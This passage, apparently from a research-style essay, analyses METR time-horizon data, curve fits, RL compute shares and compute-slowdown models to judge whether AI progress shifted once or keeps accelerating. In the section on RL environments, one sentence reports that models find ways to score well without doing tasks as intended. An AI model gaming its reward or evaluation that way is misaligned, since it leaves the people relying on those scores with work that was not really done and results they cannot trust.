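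ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks, but it would work against a false speed-up. These people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the long tasks would really be longer than METR recorded. If a tenfold increase in true length showed up in the data as only an eightfold increase, the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. The bias would therefore understate growth, and if it were equally strong at all task lengths, it would affect the old and new rates in the same proportion.

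The speed-up would be false only if METR overstated the length of long tasks but not of short ones. Such an error is most likely where METR switches from one way of timing tasks to another. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 66 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take less than a minute. METR's staff timed these and outside professionals timed most of the others, so a difference in speed between the two groups would create an artificial jump in measured task length at around one minute. But the best models' time horizons had passed one minute by March 2023, so the error would mostly affect the old growth rate.

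The switch from measured to estimated times is more concerning, because it affects most of the tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose the estimates are too long and inflate Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 2.3, the shift that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Its true horizon would be about five hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 145 days instead of 97. Growth would be only about 40% faster than under the old doubling time of roughly 200 days, instead of twice as fast. The effect would probably be smaller, because METR's fit also uses shorter tasks with measured times.

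### Could other benchmarks share the same flaw?

One way to check the speed-up is to look for it in another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. If growth in both measures sped up at the same time, the speed-up would seem less likely to be a quirk of METR's tasks.

But both measures could share an artefact. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that any claim about the pace of AI progress needs an interval scale, where each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree means the same increase in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but Lewis points out that a small gain in score could mean a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

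Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily solve this. Suppose benchmark designers have written many tasks at one level of difficulty and few just above or below it. A modest improvement would let models pass many of them at once, and ECI and time horizons might both rise sharply, even though they draw on different tests.

This objection applies less to time horizons because they are measured in hours of human work, a unit that doesn't depend on AI. An hour is twice as long as half an hour regardless of what AI systems find difficult. We can therefore say that the longest tasks agents can complete went from one hour to about 12 in a year without assuming an interval scale of ability. That growth in task length is what matters for forecasting when agents will handle month-long projects. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that the models' underlying ability has accelerated.

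Human time is a unit from outside AI, so comparing it with task difficulty can reveal artefacts directly. Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison and found an artefact between 2 and 30 minutes, a range the best models had passed by early 2025. They also found that model ability closely matches METR's horizons, but this is not independent confirmation because both are calculated from the same passes and fails. The comparison between difficulty and human time is weakest above eight hours, where most of the human times are estimates.

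## What curve fitting can and cannot settle

A single straight line no longer fits most measures of AI capability since 2023, and time horizons did not level off at about four hours, contrary to what one fitted curve implied in early 2026. But curve fitting has not settled the main question, whether the pace of progress changed suddenly or is accelerating gradually. Both patterns fit the data about equally well, and they lead to very different forecasts.

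### Testing curves on later models

A flexible enough curve can pass close to any set of points, so a good fit to past data proves little. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the earlier models only and check how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

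The study compares eight curves. In the table, *y* is the score (for METR's data, the logarithm of the time horizon) and *t* is the time since the first model.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | steady exponential |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | level jump and one-time shift |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one change of slope | steady exponential or one-time shift |
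| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | mild sustained acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | sustained acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | sustained acceleration |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | infinite at a finite date |

For time horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error on models released in the next six months. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

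On every measure except WeirdML V2, the reasoning split made the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. To judge how close the results were, Epoch AI removed single models or short stretches of data and checked whether the best predictor changed. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

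Fits that start in 2024, such as METR's doubling time of 89 days, may overstate the pace of growth since the jump. Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months for two years, with one extra doubling all at once in the middle. A single straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would give a doubling time of 3.5 months, because it spreads the jump over the whole period.

A six-month test also cannot distinguish a one-time shift from sustained acceleration. In the earlier worked example, the two paths are only 3% apart after six months, far too little to detect. The period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only about four non-overlapping six-month stretches, so a few unusual releases could change the ranking.

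WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on work under such restrictions. But only about a year of WeirdML V2 data predates reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain and a moderate speed-up would be easy to miss. The result is at most weak evidence that the speed-up is confined to certain kinds of task.

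### Nearly equal scores, different forecasts

Epoch AI took METR's horizons as given and drew curves through them. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead estimates the curve and the abilities of the models together, directly from their passes and fails. It uses item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian also applied to these tasks. In its standard two-parameter form, the probability that model *i* completes task *j* is

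$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a*, called discrimination, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When *a* is low, strong and weak models do about equally well on the task.

Moss assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount for each task. This random amount is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Moss also assumes that each model's ability follows a curve over release dates, again with a random deviation, and tried four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve.

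The four versions were nearly tied on the TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). All had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) of 0.067. Their summed log probabilities for results held out of the fit differed by at most about six points.

The forecasts were much further apart. These are the mean dates for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets:

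| Ability curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon. (The month seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, since a working month would put the straight line below one hour in December 2025.) Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

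The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks because these scores normally hold out one result at a time. Each model has its own deviation from the curve, so the analysis can predict the missing result mainly from the same model's other results, whichever curve it uses. Epoch AI's test is harder because it holds out entire models.

Moss's results still show a hint of acceleration. The power law could have bent upwards or downwards, and the best fit bent upwards. However, when Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, the data did not narrow down that date.

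The choice of curve can matter more than a large error in the horizons. Moss argues that 80% horizons should be about ten times shorter to reflect how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On the straight line, that correction delays a 125-year horizon at 80% reliability by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Replacing the line with a quadratic makes the corrected date 44 months earlier. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the 2025 paper, replied that METR's method already includes much of this variation, and Moss withdrew the claim that it does not.

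None of the four curves allows for a sudden break. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 looked better than a plain line on METR's original plot, but the public TH1.1 data did not go back far enough to test this. Kwa pointed out that METR has data back to 2019 and that most of Moss's curves looked unlikely to fit the earlier trend. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

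Moss then added the older models. The scores still differed by at most about three points, but the data now had a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. Even then, Moss did not fit a broken line, because the programs take so long to run.

The original comparison is still useful because the kink comes roughly where the TH1.1 data begin, so a straight line through those data is close to what we would expect from a one-time shift. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether growth has kept speeding up since the kink, and we cannot determine that from Moss's data.

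The older data do rule out some kinds of acceleration. Horizons grew quickly between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but if we trace the quadratic from the earlier worked example back from January 2026, its growth rate falls to zero around September 2022, and horizons would have been shrinking before then. Anyone who favours that quadratic has to say that the acceleration began later, which is itself a break in the trend.

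### A plateau that depended on how errors were counted

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, is on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve and placed the inflection point far in the future. The two results can differ this much because, as METR warns, small differences in the early, near-exponential part of an S-curve can lead to very different ceilings.

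The answer also depends on how the fit weights errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Predicting twice the true horizon is an error of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. Once squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 640 times as much as the GPT-4 error, and about 17 million times as much as the same relative error for GPT-2.

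A curve fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes depends mostly on the last few models. The data Ge and colleagues used end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, only 18% above that of GPT-5 three months earlier. On a logarithmic scale this looks like ordinary noise, but when the fit is done in minutes, a short flat stretch at the end can pull the whole curve towards a plateau.

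The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it looks far better by this measure. The typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was never meant to minimise this kind of error. They also acknowledge that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

Their more elaborate model treats a reasoning model's horizon as

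$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

where *d* is the release date, *b* is base capability, *r* is reasoning capability, and the two *γ* parameters set their contributions. For other models, the bracket equals 1. With S-curves for both *b* and *r*, the inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of errors is a poor guide to which shape is right. The S-curve version had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with exponentials, and they take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But if *γ*₂ is close to zero, the exponential version turns into a simple exponential like METR's, which had an error of only 340, so it could have done at least about as well as that. It scored so badly because the team fitted it to the models' passes and fails, then graded it on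 squared errors in minutes.

The paper also proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly until it levels off. In this simplified version, the growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of an S-curve always bends downwards, so the version cannot explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted model can explain the speed-up because its reasoning factor starts near 1 and then rises.

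Before Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was already above the single S-curve's ceiling of about four hours. METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate alone was weak evidence against the ceiling because its interval was wide. But the whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, as is the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which runs from 8.5 to 55 hours according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

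The two-component model is harder to test. It allows fast growth until June 2026, when *r* is halfway to its ceiling and the reasoning factor can at most double from then on. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in November on a different suite. These two figures are too rough to show whether growth has started to slow.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the Wharton team's S-curve at the top of a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, above repeated underestimates of solar power. It recommends expecting a trend that nobody understands to continue for about as long as it has since it last changed. The resulting forecast depends on whether the pace of AI progress changed in mid-2024. Counting from 2019, the rule gives a 22% chance that AI's rapid improvement ends within two years. If the pace did change in mid-2024,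 the current trend is only about 2.4 years old, and the chance that it changes again within two years is 45%.

### Why a kink and a bend look alike

Suppose the doubling time drops from seven months to four exactly halfway through four years of data. Over those four years, the best-fitting quadratic stays within about 18% of this kinked line, while a single measured horizon can be off by a factor of two. A year after the data end, the quadratic is twice as high as the kinked line, and after two years it is more than five times as high.

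A longer record helps less than one might expect in distinguishing a one-time shift from sustained acceleration. The table compares METR's TH1 estimates with two curves, both traced back from a horizon of five hours in January 2026. The first curve, the kink, changes from doubling every seven months to doubling every four months in July 2024. The second, the bend, follows the 10% rule, under which horizons become infinite in 2029.

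| Model | METR's estimate | Kink | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 minutes | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 126 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 212 minutes | 218 minutes |

Neither curve was adjusted to fit these models, yet from GPT-4 onwards both stay within a factor of about 2.3 of every estimate. The kink does better for GPT-4o and the bend for GPT-4. The largest difference is for GPT-2, where the bend is too high by a factor of more than five. That favours the kink, but a gentler bend would fit GPT-2 better, and basing a forecast for 2029 on a two-second horizon from 2019 would be risky.

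Analysts also chose the break date after seeing the data, whereas a standard significance test assumes the date was fixed beforehand. If ten dates are tested independently and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

In a discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which compares a straight line with one that has a break, a reader suggested that the break could be as late as mid-2024 if that made more sense given what else we know. The reader favored GRPO, an RL method published in 2024, as the explanation. We can reasonably use such knowledge to choose a date, but if we place the break where RL took off, the good fit is no longer independent evidence that RL caused the break.

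Epoch AI's reasoning split has a milder form of this problem. Holding out later models guards against curves that only fit noise, but the people who proposed separating reasoning models already knew that progress had sped up around the time those models appeared. As Epoch AI notes, companies were also using more RL and more computing power to run their models in the same few months. Splitting the models by release date or by any of these changes would produce much the same groups.

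The models also provide less independent data than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian call it "certainly wrong" to treat all the task results as independent, since success on one task in a family makes success on similar tasks more likely. Any error in the estimated times for the longest tasks also moves the horizons of all the strongest models together. If the errors in ten models' horizons have a correlation of 0.5, the average horizon is only about as precise as the average of two independent measurements.

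Without an interval scale, apparent acceleration may also come from the choice of vertical axis. Lewis describes the ECI and time-horizon plots as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and smoothly stretching the upper part of an axis makes steady progress look like acceleration. A sharp kink would still be there after such stretching, so it would be better evidence of a real change than a gentle curve. But with so few models and such large errors, we cannot tell whether the kink is sharp.

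The same difficulty also arises with a possible second break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

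dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of these data without the smaller Sonnet models. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope is compatible with its interval. Outsiders cannot check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

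## The argument that scaling reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace

Since curve fitting can't settle the question, some forecasters reason from the cause of the speed-up. In their account, AI companies used very little of their training compute for RL before 2024, so they could increase RL compute much faster than total training compute. The extra training lengthened time horizons faster than pretraining alone had. But once RL takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the extra growth in horizons should stop.

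On its own, this account implies a temporary speed-up. It supports a lasting one-time shift only with further assumptions about how much scaling RL improves agents.

### How long RL's share can keep rising

Let *s* be RL's share of training compute at the start, and let RL compute and total compute grow by factors of $g_{RL}$ and $g_{total}$ a year. RL's share after *t* years is *s* × ($g_{RL}$/$g_{total}$)^*t*, which reaches 100% when

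$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g_{RL} - \ln g_{total}}$$

Suppose RL starts at 1% of training compute and grows 100-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. RL's share then rises 25-fold a year and reaches 100% after ln 100 / ln 25 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Counting from the preview of o1 in September 2024, that would happen in February 2026, after which RL compute could grow no faster than the total.

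The answer depends heavily on both the starting share and the growth rate. This table keeps the total growing fourfold a year:

| Starting share | RL grows 30-fold a year | 100-fold | 300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 27 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 41 months | 26 months | 19 months |

### What is known about RL's share

The leading companies rarely publish these numbers, so most of them are estimates. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the training compute of the base models behind the first reasoning models. A chart from OpenAI shows that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1. Ord infers another tenfold increase for GPT-5, because it matches o3's scores with about a third of the tokens (word fragments), the same reduction that o3 achieved over o1. If so, OpenAI's RL compute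 grew 100-fold in the 11 months to August 2025, slightly faster than in the example.

xAI was close to the limit by July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 and showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably not far off.

There is less evidence for 2026. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cites a disclosure by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, that it increased RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5 and used more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining the base model. The article concludes that the leading labs also use more compute on RL than on pretraining, but one company's coding model is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their compute.

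Scaling RL further becomes expensive once RL compute roughly matches pretraining compute. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total training bill, while raising it from parity to ten times pretraining compute makes the bill 5.5 times as large.

The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, because RL needs a good base model to work on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models with different splits of compute and found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. With a ceiling of 28%, RL in the example reaches its limit after about 12 months instead of 17. Leading models are far larger. If the best share kept rising at the same rate, it would be about 50% at a trillion parameters, but this estimate extends a very short trend across a thousandfold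 increase in size.

The ceiling could also be higher than a single training run allows, because AI companies use much of their research compute for experiments and could move it into RL. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) assumes in one calculation that training gets only a tenth of research compute. Moving the rest into RL would allow about nine more months of growth at the example's pace, but the company would have to stop experimenting.

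However, RL uses up a computing budget sooner than a count of operations suggests, because it spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in RL as in pretraining.

### Whether RL caused the extra growth

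The best evidence that RL caused the speed-up is that OpenAI's models appear to have improved rapidly without a new base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and more RL compute. On TH1.1, the time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or 5.4 doublings in 15 months.

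The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, since OpenAI may also have improved its data and its models' use of tools. Epoch AI's split between reasoning models and others has the same limitation.

Growth may not return to the old trend after a single change of pace. At OpenAI, RL seems to have replaced pretraining as the source of progress instead of adding to it, so the seven-month doubling time will return only if pretraining starts producing gains again. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has now fixed its problems with pretraining, so for a while it could benefit from both RL and pretraining.

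### The rival explanation: more compute at inference

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues instead that most of the same gains came from using more compute for inference, which is the running of a finished model. A model uses more inference compute when it writes a longer chain of reasoning.

Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier Sonnet model that was probably its base. When both models reason for the same length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only slightly better. But it can make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement comes from the extra tokens.

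If this is right, the speed-up has a different limit, the cost of inference. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose an agent costs 3% as much as a person doing the same task, and horizons are growing only because companies let that percentage rise. That percentage can rise about 33-fold before the agent costs as much as the person.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replies that higher spending per task doesn't show this. An agent can be expected to need twice as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. Greenblatt counts only a rise in cost relative to human cost as inference scaling, and suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise. The post illustrates the distinction with invented data, so it doesn't test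 the claim.

A later analysis of METR's public data tested this. When current leading models succeeded at tasks near their time horizons, they cost about 3% as much as humans, and this ratio showed no upward trend from model to model. Horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

Ord found signs of rising hourly costs in a METR chart of horizons at different spending limits. In the comments on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt points out that the chart was made by cutting agents off early. An agent that knew its budget would probably do better, so the chart doesn't show the cheapest way to reach a given horizon.

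The cost data are strong evidence against the view that unsustainable spending drove the trend. They are compatible with Ord's narrower claim that RL works mainly by making long reasoning useful, since agents can use many more tokens and still be cheap compared with people. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year.

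### Why a rising share gives only a temporary speed-up

If RL caused the extra growth, and each tenfold rise in its share of training compute adds a fixed number of doublings to the time horizon, then the total gain is fixed from the start, because a share that starts at 1% can rise tenfold only twice. A company that scales RL faster gets the same gain sooner.

In the example, RL's share rises for 17 months. If time horizons double every four months instead of every seven during that period, they double 4.3 times instead of 2.5. They end up 3.6 times as long as they would have been, about 13 months ahead of the old trend. After that, they double every seven months again.

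The faster rate can last only if each increase in total compute lengthens horizons more than it used to, even after RL's share of compute stops rising. That depends on how much RL improves a model for each tenfold increase in compute.

Ord estimates that RL compute would need to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. Ord combines this difference in slope with earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times as much training compute.

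Even a one-time boost from scaling RL could leave a small lasting gain. If the benefits of RL and pretraining add up, and both now grow at the same pace as the total, progress would be a third faster than with pretraining alone. The doubling time would settle at about 5.3 months instead of seven.

Epoch AI doubts Ord's figure because it rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small cost. In one study of RL methods, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope that Ord measured, RL would be two-thirds as effective as pretraining. The same rough calculation would then give a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is about the recent rate and would make the change a true one-time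 shift.

For a single new method to keep growth fast, it has to increase how much performance improves with each increase in compute. A method that halves the compute needed for every result raises performance only once, so developers would have to find another such method each year to keep growth fast.

Longer tasks may also reduce the return from scaling RL. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that attempting a task at the edge of current ability may take more than a million tokens. If the only feedback is a pass or a fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt, whereas in pretraining it can learn from every token. By this estimate, RL provides around a millionth as much information as pretraining for each unit of compute, and even less as tasks get longer. However, the amount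 of information isn't a direct measure of its value, and GPT-5 had a horizon about 40 times as long as GPT-4o's despite this inefficiency.

RL also needs new environments, because a model learns little from a task it always passes. An environment is a task with the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups. Scaling up production without losing quality is hard, and models find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Office work, such as handling spreadsheets or customer databases, is a major area of growth. Such environments could make RL more useful without lengthening horizons much on METR's software tasks. Developers probably need a steady supply of longer software tasks to keep those horizons growing.

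### Forecasts of a slowdown and the 2026 results

Greenblatt considered the one-time explanation in the August 2025 post that split METR's data by year. The data seemed consistent with a single bump around the release of o3, followed by growth closer to the historical average. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

In the discussion, one reader suggested that developers might soon produce software environments automatically and in bulk, which could speed up progress. The reply was that easy gains from RL, along with more inference compute, had already produced the four-month doublings. More gains of this kind would keep the fast trend going but probably wouldn't speed it up again.

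Growth since then has been faster than Greenblatt expected. If horizons doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, they would reach about 16 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, though this was measured on a different task suite.

The share argument appeared in full in a forecast posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in early 2026, just after METR released TH1.1. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The author thought RL could probably not keep expanding this quickly for much more than another year. His or her best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

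Even then, horizons would stay about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, because doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 on the old trend. AI companies would be about two years ahead of that trend without having increased their compute any faster than before.

METR's November 2026 doubling time, which Faisal reports as 3.6 months, shows no obvious slowdown. Someone who still expects one has several possible answers.

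A trend fitted over several years is slow to reflect a change in pace. METR's doubling time may come from a straight line through models released since early 2024. Suppose those models were released at even intervals and horizons doubled every 3.5 months until the end of 2025. If growth then slowed gradually until horizons were doubling every seven months in November 2026, the line would give a doubling time of 3.65 months, almost exactly METR's figure. Even an abrupt return to seven months in January 2026 would raise it only to about 4.0 months.

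The horizons themselves are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every 3.5 months from there, they would have reached about 56 hours a year later, compared with about 33 hours under the gradual slowdown and about 19 under the abrupt one. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is between the projections for uninterrupted growth and the gradual slowdown. The uncertainty is too large to choose between those two, but an abrupt return to the old trend looks unlikely.

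The slowdown may also be late. If RL started at 0.1% of training compute instead of 1%, it would run out of room to grow in November 2026 instead of February. November is also the date if RL started at 1% but grew about 33-fold a year. Ord expected RL could grow another 10- or 100-fold after GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive. This explanation is reasonable, but while RL's share of compute stays secret, its defenders can choose assumptions that give almost any date.

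Another cause may instead have taken over from RL, such as better pretraining or AI systems that help with research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of Anthropic's acceleration, though METR had no decisive evidence. If another cause did take over, RL could still explain what happened in 2024 and 2025, but the forecast would be wrong, because horizons would keep growing quickly as the new source of growth replaced the old one.

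Errors in the human task times are a weaker excuse, since ErnestScribbler found that they barely affect the doubling time.

### When total compute grows more slowly

Both the old seven-month trend and the faster one have depended on rapidly growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues work out what happens when that growth slows. They start from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute, so

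$$g_H = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_H$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that experiments need compute. In the long run, $g_A$ is then proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute.

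If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate is halved and the horizon's doubling time becomes twice as long, going from seven months to 14, or from 3.6 months to 7.2. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, halving compute's growth rate still cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45%, instead of 50%.

The formula also shows how quickly algorithms would have to improve to sustain a 3.6-month doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. With training compute growing fourfold a year, these estimates reproduce the old seven-month trend, because they derived the 3.5 from that trend. With the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to become about 40 times as efficient each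 year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. A new method like RL might deliver gains of that size for a year or two while developers scale it up, but they would have to continue every year to sustain the faster doubling time.

The evidence for a constant *ε* is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stays the same while compute varies. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

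There is also a theoretical reason to expect a steady relationship between training compute and time horizons. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a series of independent steps, each with a small chance *e* of a fatal error. An agent then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps. At a 1% error rate that is about 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, so horizons should rise as a power of compute.

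This explains the straight line better than it explains the speed of growth. Under a standard scaling law for pretraining, using about 90 times as much compute would halve the error rate, and that would only double the horizon. Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, the same increase in compute makes the horizon almost eight times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown delayed the projected date for a one-month horizon by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require happens in the slow period.

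Those dates start from the seven-month trend and now look too late. A working month is about two doublings beyond GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon. That would put a one-month horizon in mid-2027 at the current rate and early 2028 at the old rate, both before compute growth is expected to slow much.

A temporary speed-up can therefore matter more if growth later slows. When horizons double every seven months, a tenfold lead equals about two years of growth. If slower growth in compute stretches the doubling time to 14 months, the same lead equals about four years.

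How soon this happens depends partly on how much of the world's compute the leading companies can get. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their shares over the next few years, but that scaling beyond that would require an economic transformation. Their share of the world's compute, like RL's share of training compute, can't exceed 100%. Once their share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth in the time horizon then slows too. They assume that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute.

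## The argument that growth will keep accelerating

Two arguments point to sustained acceleration, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that as tasks get longer, the same added skill may extend the time horizon by more and more, so horizons could grow ever faster even if AI itself improved steadily. The second is that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner.

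### Why later doublings might need less skill

Kokotajlo argues that each doubling of the time horizon requires fewer new skills than the one before. An agent that can finish a one-day project may still lack abilities that a two-day project requires, such as noticing that an early decision was wrong. An agent that can finish a one-month project must already have most of these abilities, so it needs few new ones to finish a two-month project.

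Kokotajlo also points to the limiting case of an agent that does as well as skilled people on tasks of every length, and so has no finite horizon. Steady exponential growth gives a finite horizon on every date, so if AI ever gets that good, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

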